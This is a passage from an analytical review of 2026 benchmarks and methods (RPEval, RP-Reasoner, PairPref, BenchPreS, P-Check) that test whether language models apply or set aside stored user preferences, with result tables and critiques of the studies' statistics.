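Ordinary retrieval is badly suited to keeping such preferences out of the prompt, though that would be the simpler solution. Predicting the label from the similarity between preference and request gave the right answer 36% of the time overall and 30% for "ignore", close to guessing. For example, a search for sleep audio will turn up a remark about liking strong rhythms. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from the same month, reports that memory systems retrieve material even when none of it bears on the request.

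### Do larger models ignore preferences less well?

The RPEval researchers report an "inverse scaling effect": in the selection task, more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences.

The single-preference scores don't fit the claim. Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest of the four models, does worst, scoring 2% on the basic prompt and 6% with the reminder. With the reminder, DeepSeek-V3, a much larger open model, scores 38%, GPT-4.1 scores 28% and GPT-5 scores 12%. At most, one could argue that scores rise with size and then fall. With 50 requests per model, the gap between Qwen and GPT-5 is only three requests, but DeepSeek's lead over both is too large to be luck. Nobody can attribute the fall to size, because OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and GPT-5 is also a reasoning model.

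Other parts of the study give the claim more support. When a request comes with several stated preferences and all of them should be ignored, Qwen labels every one correctly in 18% of cases, DeepSeek in 8%, GPT-4.1 in 5% and GPT-5 in none. In the single-preference writing task, Qwen ignores 46% of the preferences it should ignore, and the larger models ignore 2% to 7%.

But a model can score well on "ignore" just by using preferences less often. On the writing task, Qwen follows only 60% of the preferences that should dominate, while the others follow 96% to 100%. If a model used preferences at the same rate whatever the request, its "ignore" and "dominate" scores would add up to about 100. With the basic prompt, the totals are 106 for Qwen, 98 for DeepSeek, 106 for GPT-4.1 and 107 for GPT-5. By this rough measure, none of them is selective on the writing task. The larger models use preferences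 more often, which raises their "dominate" scores and lowers their "ignore" scores.

The newer models also show no clear trend with size. Jang and colleagues found that they correctly suppressed 81% of stated preferences at 8 billion parameters, 75% at 14 billion, 80% at 27 billion and 74% at 31 billion. Trends based on many more models have reversed before. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested larger models on eleven tasks that had shown inverse scaling and found that only four still did.

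### How RP-Reasoner works

A user who wanted a strong rhythm at bedtime would probably have mentioned it. RP-Reasoner turns this kind of inference into a procedure. The idea comes from *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012), which models a listener who works out what a speaker means by assuming that the speaker is trying to be informative.

Call the request *q*, the stored preference *m* and the user's intent *i*, which is to have the preference ignored, used in support or allowed to dominate. By Bayes' rule,

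P(*i* | *q*, *m*) ∝ P(*q* | *i*, *m*) × P(*i* | *m*).

The first term on the right is the probability that a user with that intent would word the request this way. The second is the probability that someone with this preference would have that intent. A language model can't easily supply either probability, so RP-Reasoner ranks the three intents on each term, adds the two ranks and picks the intent with the lowest total, breaking ties at random.

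The model ranks the wording by constructing what the user would ideally have asked under each intent and estimating how far that is from the real request. Suppose the user asked, "What can I listen to so that I fall asleep?" The distances and ranks in this example are invented.

| Intent | Ideal request | Distance | Wording rank | Plausibility rank | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore | What can I listen to at bedtime? | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
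| Support | What can I listen to at bedtime, perhaps with a beat? | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Dominate | Which strongly rhythmic music can I fall asleep to? | 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

"Ignore" wins, so the model that writes the answer is told to leave out the rhythms.

If Δᵢ is the distance for intent *i*, the wording rank is

rank(*i*) = 1 + the number of other intents *j* with Δⱼ < Δᵢ.

The main text of the RPEval paper reverses the inequality, which would give the best rank to the worst match. In the example, the wording ranks would become 3, 2 and 1, all three totals would be 4, and RP-Reasoner would have to choose at random. The printed formula is evidently a mistake, because the paper's description in words and the algorithm in its appendix both give the best rank to the smallest distance.

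The plausibility rank also differs from the formula. P(*i* | *m*) depends only on the preference, but the prompt that produces the ranking also shows the model the request. If the model were shown only that someone likes strong rhythms, it might rank "support" first and "ignore" second. Both would then total 3, and RP-Reasoner would choose between them at random.

Probabilities could break that tie. If the wording had probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 under "ignore", "support" and "dominate", and the intents themselves had probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the products would be 0.21, 0.10 and 0.02. "Ignore" would win with 64% of the total. Ranks don't show that the wording fits "ignore" much better than "support". In practice, the model reasons in words and returns an order without calculating distances.

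RP-Reasoner is more structured than a reminder, but it isn't a personalised rubric. It produces one instruction per preference, such as "ignore the first and let the second dominate", without criteria for a good answer or weights to trade them off. A rubric for the sleep request might require slow, quiet audio that lasts long enough, while RP-Reasoner determines only whether the rhythms belong in the answer. Its results therefore support deciding explicitly whether a preference is relevant, but they don't show whether a method like PREF would help.

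### What RP-Reasoner improves

With a single stated preference, RP-Reasoner raises the "ignore" scores to between 50% and 70% in selection and between 70% and 78% in writing. People still score higher in selection, at 86%. In writing, the three larger models still follow 98% to 100% of the preferences that should dominate, so the improvement doesn't come from ignoring every preference.

Extra computation isn't the main reason for RP-Reasoner's advantage either. RP-Reasoner uses about twice as much computation as step-by-step reasoning. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 reason through the selection task three times and take a majority vote. When requests came with several preferences, voting got every label right for 13% of requests with GPT-4.1 and 12% with GPT-5, compared with 27% and 30% for RP-Reasoner.

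The prompts differ in other ways, though. RP-Reasoner's include fuller definitions of the labels, such as a note that a user with a "support" preference would also accept a general answer. The prompts it is compared with have only the short definitions. In the writing task, RP-Reasoner's final prompt also asks for a concise, direct response, which leaves less room for irrelevant details such as mini vases.

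Part of the gain may also come from deciding first which preferences apply. Jang and colleagues had models label the preferences in a separate call, then answer using those labels, without ranking intents. On RPEval's stated preferences, leakage fell from 8.1–8.9 to 4.5–5.2. Labelling and answering in a single call achieved most of this reduction, with leakage of 4.9–5.6. The RPEval study didn't test deciding without ranking in its writing task, so we can't tell from it how much the ranking adds.

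Models do worse when a request comes with several preferences. In some of these requests none of the preferences apply, and in the others only one to three do. The table gives the percentage of written answers that treated every preference correctly.

| Model | All irrelevant, basic prompt | All irrelevant, RP-Reasoner | Some relevant, basic prompt | Some relevant, RP-Reasoner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
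| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 | 42 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 63 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 55 | 1 | 4 |

Nearly all of the improvement is on requests where nothing stored about the user matters. An assistant with no memory would get all of those right. They make up about 40% of the requests, judging by the combined scores, so it would score about 40% overall, compared with 19% to 26% for RP-Reasoner. It would also treat 80% of the individual preferences correctly, since 641 of the 803 should be ignored, compared with 49% to 60% for RP-Reasoner. But it could never apply a preference that matters, such as the vegetarian's, so the mixed requests are the better test of selectivity.

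On the mixed requests, RP-Reasoner is better at selecting preferences than at writing answers. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 label every preference correctly in 29%, 20% and 23% of cases, but their written answers get everything right in only 4%, 1% and 4%. Some of this drop may come from the judge, because it's hard to tell from a finished answer whether a preference supported it or dominated it. Even so, the selection scores alone would greatly overstate the quality of the answers users read.

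### Failures from a commercial assistant

The researchers also tried the four prompts on cases from a large commercial assistant. The first two score columns give the percentage of answers that treated every preference correctly. The last two give the judge's overall severity rating from 0 to 5, where lower is better.

| Prompt | Correct, RPEval | Correct, commercial | Severity, RPEval | Severity, commercial |
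| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic prompt | 1.3 | 48.2 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Reminder | 1.3 | 12.6 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Step by step | 6.7 | 34.2 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| RP-Reasoner | 24.0 | 73.4 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

On RPEval, the percentages correspond to 2, 2, 10 and 36 of the 150 requests with several preferences. They don't match the results of any of the four models above, none of which got more than 2% right with step-by-step reasoning.

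The commercial cases are failures that developers from the assistant's product team helped to summarise and screen, not a sample of ordinary conversations. Because the assistant's original answers were all bad, almost any change of prompt could look like an improvement. The basic prompt gets 48.2% of the cases right without any special method. The paper reports that RP-Reasoner resolves about 80% of the failures, but compared with the basic prompt it reduces the share of wrong answers from 51.8% to 26.6%, or by about half, which is still a useful gain. The cases can't show how often RP-Reasoner would spoil an answer that had been fine.

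The way the developers chose the cases might also help explain the strangest result, that the reminder cut the share of correct answers from 48.2% to 12.6%. If the assistant already used a prompt much like the reminder, the developers would have collected exactly the cases on which such a prompt fails, and running it again would reproduce the failures. The basic prompt would look better partly because nobody had selected cases on which it fails. This is speculation, since it depends on what the assistant's prompt contained.

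The reminder may also have done harm. It puts the instruction to refer to the user's preferences before the note that some of them may not fit, and a model could give more weight to the instruction. The benchmark offers little support for this explanation, because the model got two requests right with each of the basic prompt and the reminder, and a score that low could hardly fall. Running all four prompts on a random sample of the assistant's conversations, including those that went well, would show whether the reminder does harm and how often RP-Reasoner drops a preference that the user needed.

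## PairPref and BenchPreS: more precise instructions on current models

RPEval's reminder told models to decide whether a preference was relevant, and it barely helped. Relevance may be the wrong test, because a preference can be relevant and still be wrong to follow. A user's taste for very spicy food is relevant whenever they order dinner, even when they are sharing the dish with someone who can't eat spicy food. PairPref, which Lu and colleagues published in September 2026, consists of cases like this. It tests several wordings of the instruction on models from 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

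The two situations in each pair share a preference and a request, but the preference fits only one of them. In one pair, a user who needs food to be "genuinely hot" asks what to order at a noodle place. In the situation where the preference fits, nobody else is eating from the user's bowl. In the other, someone sharing the bowl "has been hiccuping after the table sauce", and the model has to infer that the sauce was too spicy for that person.

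For the selection task, the model picks from four replies, which are the same in both situations:

- a Sichuan hot pot at the highest heat with extra chillies, which follows the preference
- a lighter hot pot at medium heat, which departs from the preference and acknowledges it
- a mild beef noodle soup, which departs from it without comment
- advice to check whether a restaurant is still delivering, which doesn't answer the question

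In the writing task, the model answers without seeing any replies. In both tasks, the prompt lists the preference along with 15 other facts about the user, so the model doesn't have to search a long conversation for it. The 1,227 pairs cover 45 preferences.

### How the selectivity score works

PairPref's main measure is a subtraction:

selectivity = (% of fitting situations where the model uses the preference) − (% of unfitting situations where it uses the preference)

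In the selection task, Opus 5 picks the reply that follows the preference in 76.4% of situations where the preference fits and 11.5% of those where it doesn't. Its selectivity is the difference, 64.9 points. A perfect model would score 100, and a model that always or never used the preference would score 0. A general tendency to use or ignore preferences made RPEval's "ignore" scores hard to interpret, but selectivity doesn't reward it.

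Opus 5 has the highest selectivity of the eight models, though its 95% confidence interval runs from 58.2 to 70.6 and overlaps with those of several others. Six models score between 51 and 58. Grok 4.6, from SpaceXAI, scores only 17.7 because it picks the preference-following reply in 57.4% of situations where the preference doesn't fit.

The researchers also tested the models with parts of the prompt removed. Without the circumstances, the models picked the preference-following reply in 83% to 90% of cases on both sides, and selectivity fell to about zero. Without the list of facts about the user, selectivity fell only to between 28 and 37 points in the five models tested. A model can reject extra chillies when the other diner is hiccuping, even if the prompt doesn't mention that the user loves chillies. More than half of these models' selectivity could therefore come from common sense about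 the situation and the replies rather than from the preference.

Two people checked a sample of 200 pairs, but the researchers had first revised the situations in 107 of them. Both checkers agreed with the original labels for all 93 unrevised pairs and for 87 of the revised ones. The models were tested on the original wording, so the labels for the more doubtful pairs are less certain than the overall agreement of 90% suggests. In the fitting situations, both checkers accepted the preference-following reply in only 78.5% of pairs, so models may have passed it over in some cases because it was a poor reply.

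### The same pairs without the replies

In the writing task, another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scores how far each answer relies on the preference, with 0 for no reliance, 0.5 for implicit and 1 for explicit or central reliance. A pair counts as successful if the tested model uses the preference in the fitting situation, doesn't use it at all in the unfitting one, and completes the request both times. The table gives selectivity in points and the other two measures as percentages of pairs.

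| Model | Selectivity, selection | Selectivity, writing | Preference used in both written answers | Both written answers right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 | 1.5 | 88.7 | 9.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.6 | 6.8 | 83.6 | 10.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.6 | 10.9 | 71.0 | 17.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 56.6 | 3.3 | 90.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.0 | 14.0 | 75.1 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.5 | 10.7 | 81.3 | 13.5 |
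| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.3 | 8.3 | 81.2 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 17.7 | 2.8 | 92.0 | 3.6 |

Opus 5 is the most selective model when choosing a reply but the least selective when writing one. When writing, it uses the preference in both answers in 88.7% of pairs. When choosing, it picks the preference-following reply in both situations in at most 10% of pairs. That limit is the difference between the 76.4% of fitting situations where it picks that reply and the 66.4% of pairs where it gets both situations right.

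A model that can choose the right answer doesn't always write one itself, even for the same pair. Opus 5 chose correctly in both situations for 719 of the pairs scored in both tasks. When it wrote its own answers for those 719 pairs, it used the preference in both situations for 641 of them, or 89.2%.

In another pair, the user insists on single-origin coffee poured by hand and asks what to get at a market stall. In the situation where this preference doesn't fit, the only coffee their prepaid wristband can pay for comes from a self-serve urn. Opus 5 chose the reply recommending the house drip coffee, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn, spend the credit on food and walk to another coffee shop later. The judge marked this answer as a failure. A coffee purist might agree with the advice, although it puts off the order the user asked about.

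The scoring is strict in other ways too. Implicit reliance counts as use, so a sensible compromise can fail. In the noodle pair, for example, the approved mild soup comes with chilli oil on the side, and the judge might count a written answer with that detail as relying on the preference. The researchers also left out pairs in which an answer offered two alternatives without choosing one ("X if alone, Y with company"), although a user might find such an answer helpful.

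Nobody compared the judge's scores for written answers with human scores. But when the researchers removed the facts about the user, the six models' average reliance scores in situations where the preference didn't fit fell from between 65 and 84 out of 100 to between 7 and 16. False alarms by the judge therefore can't explain most of the overuse.

### Three versions of the instruction

Lu and colleagues compared three instructions. The default tells the model to use the stored facts when they are relevant, without forcing them into the answer. The bare version leaves out the part about relevance. The strict version distinguishes whether a preference is true from whether it applies. For example, a user who loves spicy food should still order something mild on some nights.

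The table shows how often each model picked the preference-following reply, in per cent, and the resulting selectivity in points.

| Model | Unfitting, default | Unfitting, bare | Unfitting, strict | Fitting, default | Fitting, strict | Selectivity, default | Selectivity, strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 67.6 | 64.9 | 64.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 18.3 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 76.0 | 68.9 | 57.6 | 56.9 |
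| GPT-6 Astra | 14.7 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 71.2 | 66.0 | 56.6 | 58.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 | 8.1 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 56.6 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9 | 25.3 | 19.0 | 78.9 | 80.3 | 56.0 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.0 | 25.7 | 15.2 | 76.4 | 72.4 | 53.5 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 20.3 | 22.2 | 11.0 | 71.6 | 67.6 | 51.3 | 56.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 57.4 | 57.0 | 39.0 | 75.1 | 69.6 | 17.7 | 30.6 |

Telling the models to use facts when relevant made almost no difference. Without that clause, misuse rose by less than 3 points in six models, stayed the same in Opus 5 and fell slightly in Grok.

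A side experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests why. They gave a classifier the preference, the request and the situation, and it judged the preference relevant in both situations in 98.6% of pairs. An instruction about relevance therefore can't separate the two situations. When they asked the classifier whether to apply the preference, its answer was yes in 87.9% of fitting situations and 25.2% of unfitting ones, a selectivity of 62.7. That is close to Opus 5's score in selection, even though the classifier wasn't shown the four replies. So a model can make this decision without ready-made answers if prompted for it directly. Lu and colleagues suggest having a model decide first and then write, but they didn't test this.

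The strict version cut misuse in every model. For Opus 5, misuse fell from 11.5% to 3.6%, but appropriate use also fell, by 8.8 points, so its selectivity dropped slightly. The instruction made Opus 5 use preferences less often without making it better at telling when they fit. That could still suit a user who minds a misplaced preference more than a missed one. Grok, which had the most misuse to begin with, gained the most selectivity, 13 points. Gemini was the only model whose appropriate use rose as its misuse fell.

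*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between two other prompts. One told models to ignore stored memories unless the task clearly needed them. The other was a safety prompt that the researchers wrote by hand from their grading criteria, as a general rubric rather than one for a particular user. Models given the restrictive prompt had a lower rate of cross-domain leakage, where a memory from one part of a user's life turns up in an unrelated answer (28.1% against 42.6%). But they also more often failed to use helpful memories (31.6% against 22.0%).

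In writing, the strict version helped less consistently. Lu and colleagues report results for five models, again as percentages of pairs.

| Model | Used in both, default | Used in both, strict | Both right, default | Both right, strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0 | 54.0 | 17.9 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.1 | 72.5 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 90.8 | 85.2 | 5.7 | 10.3 |
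| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.3 | 84.6 | 13.5 | 11.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 83.6 | 85.5 | 10.6 | 9.5 |

GPT-6 Astra improved a good deal but still used the preference in both answers more than half the time. DeepSeek and Kimi got slightly worse. The study has no writing results for Opus 5 with the strict version, so Opus 5's drop to 3.6% misuse applies only to choosing a reply.

The length of the fact list doesn't explain the misuse either. Cutting the list from 16 facts to the preference and four closely related facts raised misuse in selection in four of the five models tested. Moving the facts from a list into earlier turns of the conversation also raised it a little in every model.

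### A prompt that works better in formal letters

BenchPreS, from March 2026, tests whether models drop a user's preferred style when writing to someone else. In one example, a user who likes jokes and emojis in everyday chat needs a letter asking a court clerk for a filing extension. Each of the ten fictional users has about 150 stored facts, including five preferences about how the assistant writes, such as its tone, its persona or the nickname it uses. The model writes to 39 recipients for each user, including tax officers, landlords and doctors.

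That makes 1,950 decisions about single preferences. According to Jang and colleagues, who reused the benchmark, the model should apply the preference in 663 of them and not in the other 1,287. For example, bold text may suit a letter to a tax officer, but a humorous tone doesn't. Three of the researchers labelled the cases independently and kept only those on which all three agreed.

All ten models could list every stored preference when asked, so recall wasn't the problem. With the default prompt, Google's Gemini 3 Pro applied 89% of the preferences that suited the letter and 86% of those that didn't. GPT-5.2 did best, applying 87% of the suitable preferences and 41% of the unsuitable ones. The small Mistral 7B applied the fewest unsuitable preferences, 38%, but only half of the suitable ones.

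*BenchPreS* also tests a selectivity prompt on four of the models. The prompt adds two sentences, which instruct the model to include only preferences appropriate for the task and to suppress any that would violate the task's norms or expectations. The first four score columns show the percentage of preferences applied. The last two show the rate for suitable preferences minus the rate for unsuitable ones, as in PairPref.

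| Model | Unsuitable, default | Unsuitable, with prompt | Suitable, default | Suitable, with prompt | Selectivity, default | Selectivity, with prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86 | 13 | 89 | 85 | 2 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 | 14 | 88 | 85 | 35 | 71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41 | 22 | 87 | 87 | 46 | 65 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61 | 41 | 88 | 85 | 26 | 44 |

These are large gains in a writing task, and appropriate use fell by at most 4 points. Gemini 3 Pro went from the least selective of the four models to the most selective, so its default score mostly reflected the instructions in the prompt. BenchPreS correctly concludes that prompting doesn't fully solve the problem. Each letter involves 3.3 unsuitable preferences on average. If Gemini applies each of them 12.8% of the time, independently, about 36% of its letters will contain at least one (1 − 0.872^3.3).

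This prompt may have had a much larger effect than PairPref's strict instruction partly because the default prompts differ. *BenchPreS*'s default tells the model to consider the stored facts when responding, which may encourage overuse, whereas PairPref's default already asks for restraint. Another possible reason is that the norms of a letter to a court are well known, while PairPref's models have to work out what a hiccup or a nearly empty wristband means.

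The studies also use different kinds of preferences. A model can leave jokes out of a letter without changing the rest, but to ignore a preference for hot food it has to choose a different dish. The studies tested different models too, so we can't tell which of these reasons matters most. Together, they suggest that an instruction works better when it names a standard the model can already apply.

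The effect of reasoning depended on the prompt. The researchers compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3 235B and of K-EXAONE, a model from LG. With the default prompt, reasoning increased the use of both suitable and unsuitable preferences. With the selectivity prompt, the reasoning version of Qwen3 used suitable preferences more often and unsuitable ones less often than the non-reasoning version.

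A plausible explanation is that reasoning may help a model carry out whichever task it has adopted, and that the prompt influences whether that task is to satisfy the user's preferences or to judge whether they are appropriate. In one failure, the model's written reasoning turned the preferences into a checklist and ticked off the school-newsletter format, the sarcasm and the nickname "Joker". In a successful case, the written reasoning went through the same kind of list but checked whether each item belonged in a letter to an immigration office.

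*Remembered as Brief* (2026) studies how stored preferences such as "keep it brief" can also spoil an answer by making an assistant leave out a warning the user needs. In scenarios where the user faced a choice, two models never picked an option without explaining the trade-off when the stored facts were neutral. With a preference planted in memory, the models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 80% to 95% of answers.

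An added instruction mostly led the model to include a disclaimer. The missing content came back when the model first decided what the answer had to say and then simplified it. Similarly, Jang and colleagues found that models let fewer unwanted preferences into their answers when they decide which ones apply before writing.

### Two controls from studies of uncertainty

A reminder adds words to the prompt as well as meaning, so a proper control would replace it with a neutral sentence. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) ran this control. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether giving models a structured history of the user's preferences helps. Both papers found very small effects.

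The two October studies test what a model does when a preference is missing, unclear or out of date, so their results don't directly address whether a reminder makes a model follow a preference. PairPref and BenchPreS use preferences that are known and still valid, which the model must either follow or set aside.

Li and colleagues set logic problems, such as choosing an apartment for a group when one person's ranking is incomplete. If the same apartment is best whatever the missing part of the ranking is, the model should choose it. If the best choice depends on the missing part, the model should ask about it. If no apartment meets both the budget and the commute limit, the model should propose relaxing one of them.

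In 1,080 problems, the reminder told the model it could ask questions and relax constraints when necessary. The neutral sentence told it to apply the stated rule and select the logically appropriate next step. Both versions also told it to use only the supplied information.

| Model | Correct decisions, neutral | Correct decisions, reminder | Errors corrected | New errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
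| GPT-6 Astra | 94.8% | 95.2% | 16 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89.6% | 90.6% | 47 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.3% | 95.9% | 18 | 11 |

All three differences between corrections and new errors are small enough to be chance. If the reminder had no effect, corrections and new errors would be equally likely, and the standard error of the difference would be the square root of their total. For Claude Sonnet 5, the difference is 10 and the standard error is √84, or about 9. Each model answered each version once, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

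The reminder had little room to help because the models were already right about 90% of the time or more, and the problem itself had explained the options. PrefEval's reminder had far more room to help, and a neutral sentence probably wouldn't have produced such large gains. Comparing a reminder with a neutral control sentence matters more when the gains are only a few points, as they were for most models with RPEval's reminder in the selection task.

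In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues told the model exactly what an answer had to contain, including its fields and the form of any question or correction. This raised correct decisions by 2 to 5 points. When they also asked the model to give evidence for its decision, the total gain was 5 to 8 points. These instructions are closer to a rubric than to a reminder, though they were the same for everyone.

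The study also shows that choosing an answer isn't always easier than writing one. When the models picked from four ready-made answers instead of writing their own, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini made slightly more correct decisions, but Claude Sonnet 5's share of correct decisions fell from 90.6% to 83.4%. It chose to ask or relax a constraint unnecessarily nearly twice as often.

Dey and colleagues study preferences that change over time. For example, a user says they prefer savoury food, later mentions exploring local bakeries, and eventually says they have come to enjoy something sweet. The model should act on the preference while it is established, but ask, check or offer alternatives once it becomes uncertain. If the user revises the preference, the model can also acknowledge the change and adapt.

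The structured history labelled each preference as established, uncertain or revised, using the benchmark's correct labels. The prompt template lists each preference and its status but doesn't repeat what the user likes, so it isn't a restatement in the sense used so far. Across eight models without the structured history, the share of answers with a suitable strategy was 83% for established preferences, 37% for uncertain ones and 48% for revised ones. Adding it changed those shares by −0.6, +0.4 and +0.8 percentage points, respectively.

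A model that knows a preference is uncertain still has to decide what to do about it. When Dey and colleagues named a suitable strategy in the prompt, such as checking whether the preference still held, the models carried it out on 95% of turns. When choosing among ready-made answers, they recognised a suitable strategy 82% of the time for uncertain preferences, where guessing would get 50%. They had trouble choosing a strategy themselves while writing, and giving them a correct label for the preference barely helped.

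## P-Check and GRASP: using personal rubrics to produce answers

Models follow a strategy named in the prompt more reliably than they choose one while writing. A rubric that states what one user wants might therefore help a model write, but PREF used its rubrics only to score existing answers. Later researchers have used rubrics to pick the best of several drafts, to guide the writing model by adding them to its prompt, and to train it. Most of their experiments use implicit preferences, so a model has to infer the rubric from the user's past choices or questions.

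### How P-Check weighs criteria

In *P-Check*, Seo and Lee (2026) train a small model to write a checklist for each user and question. They argue that checklists written by a prompted model often contain trivial criteria that nearly any decent answer meets, and that these obscure the criteria the user cares about. They take this as a premise and don't count how many criteria are trivial.

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give better evidence, in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, that a rubric can describe a user correctly and still be useless for telling answers apart. They prompted Qwen3-8B to write criteria from a user's past Amazon reviews, then checked which new reviews met all of them. The user's own reviews passed 93.1% of the time, and the best imitations by a model passed 93.0%. When they trained the model only to write criteria that the user's own reviews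 would meet, practically every imitation passed too.

Seo and Lee ran two preliminary experiments to test whether models can find and use the right criteria. The data came from 100 people in PRISM, a dataset in which people chat with language models and rate the answers. In the first, a model received a person's history and a new question, then chose between a checklist that justified the person's preferred answer and one that justified the rejected answer. It did little better than guessing.

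In the second experiment, the model predicted which answers a person would prefer, using a checklist based on that person's other choices for the same question. The checklist improved its predictions notably, while a prose description of the person helped only slightly. The model could therefore use a good checklist, even though it had trouble recognising one.

P-Check builds its training data in three steps:

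1. GPT-4o-mini summarises a user's past choices. It then compares the answer the user chose for a question with one they rejected, and writes criteria that only the chosen answer meets.
2. The researchers find three users with very different tastes, and a model writes an answer to the same question for each of them. These answers join the rejected one in a comparison set.
3. A model scores every answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion. A criterion gets more weight the better it separates the chosen answer from the comparison set.

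The answers in the second step are a model's guesses at what those other users would like, not answers they chose.

Let *p*ₖ be the chosen answer's score on criterion *k*, and *n*ₖ the average score of the comparison answers. *P* and *N* are the totals over all criteria. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

saliencyₖ = (*N* − *n*ₖ) ÷ (*P* − *p*ₖ) − *N* ÷ *P*.

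The ratio *N* ÷ *P* measures how close the comparison answers come to the chosen one. If removing a criterion raises the ratio, that criterion was helping to distinguish the chosen answer from the others. P-Check sets negative saliencies to zero and rescales the rest so they add up to one.

Suppose the user who dislikes fish chose an answer about katsu curry. With the invented scores below, *N* ÷ *P* is 8 ÷ 18, or 0.44.

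| Criterion | Chosen answer | Comparison answers | Ratio without this criterion | Saliency | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains no fish | 10 | 2 | 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Says what is in the dish | 8 | 6 | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.20 | −0.24 | 0 |

The second criterion also favours the chosen answer, by 8 to 6, but it gets no weight because the formula gives weight only to criteria that separate the answers better than the whole checklist does. In a checklist of two criteria, at most one can therefore have a positive weight, though a longer checklist can have several.

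P-Check then turns the weights into labels. The heaviest criteria, which together make up the first 40% of the total weight, are "essential". The next heaviest, up to 90% of the total, are "important", and the rest are "optional". A Llama model with 3 billion parameters learns to write the labelled checklist from only the user's summary and the question. To score a new answer, a judge model marks it on each criterion, with essential criteria weighted 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. P-Check learns its original weights from people's choices, whereas PREF prompts a model for them.

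### From better scoring to better answers

In the first test, the judge chooses between two answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. PRISM and Chatbot Arena record which answers people preferred, and BESPOKE provides ratings of how well answers fit a user, so the correct choice doesn't depend on P-Check's criteria. The figures below are accuracies in per cent, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge.

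| What the judge uses | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | BESPOKE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user's history | 52.8 | 53.6 | 55.5 |
| A persona (a prose description of the user) and examples | 55.2 | 58.8 | 54.7 |
| Free-form reasoning about the user | 55.5 | 55.8 | 61.4 |
| P-Check without saliency weights | 60.0 | 58.5 | 66.7 |
| P-Check | 65.1 | 61.6 | 75.5 |

The free-form reasoning is the best comparison because it starts from the same user summary and its model was trained on the same choices. The unweighted checklist beats it by 3 to 5 points, and weighting adds another 3 to 9. On all three datasets, weighting contributes more than the checklist format. The margins of error are 1 to 4 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

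The checklists also help much stronger judges. With GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy rises from 58.9% to 64.8% on PRISM and from 63.3% to 77.7% on BESPOKE, even though a far smaller model writes the checklists. But P-Check is not always the most accurate method. With a 3-billion-parameter model on PRISM, it gets 60.9%, while a reward model (one trained to score answers) that is also given a persona gets 61.4%.

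Seo and Lee then used P-Check to produce answers to BESPOKE's questions in three ways. In the first, a Llama model wrote ten drafts and P-Check picked one. In the second, P-Check labelled pairs of drafts as better and worse, and they trained the model on those labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answers more likely. In the third, the model revised a draft with the checklist in its prompt. The table gives an LLM judge's score, where higher is better. The single draft came from a model that had already been given a summary of the user.

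| Use of the rubric | Single draft | Persona | Free-form reasoning | P-Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picking one of ten drafts | 51.6 | 52.1 | 54.9 | 59.8 |
| Training on labelled drafts | 51.6 | 52.5 | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Revising a draft | 51.6 | 54.5 | not tested | about 59 |

The judge rates an answer's depth, tone and style, and how well it meets the user's needs. It bases these ratings on a human-annotated account of what the user wanted, not on P-Check's checklist. The answers also share more wording with those accounts, so the judge's ratings aren't the only evidence of improvement.

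Picking one of ten drafts gives the user a better answer, but it takes more computation and doesn't make the model better at writing. The model uses the rubric while writing only when it revises. On BESPOKE, P-Check derives its checklist from the same user summary that serves as the persona, so the checklist's lead of 4 to 5 points over the persona is the study's closest comparison between a rubric and a restatement. The comparison is inexact because the checklist is specific to the question, whereas the persona describes the user in general. The model that writes the checklist has also learned from other people's choices which criteria tend to matter.

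When the model criticised and rewrote its own draft without user-specific feedback, the score fell to 51.2. For drafts written without any information about the user, this self-revision lowered the score from 50.3 to 48.3, while the checklist raised it to about 59. Part of the checklist's gain must come from telling the model about the user for the first time.

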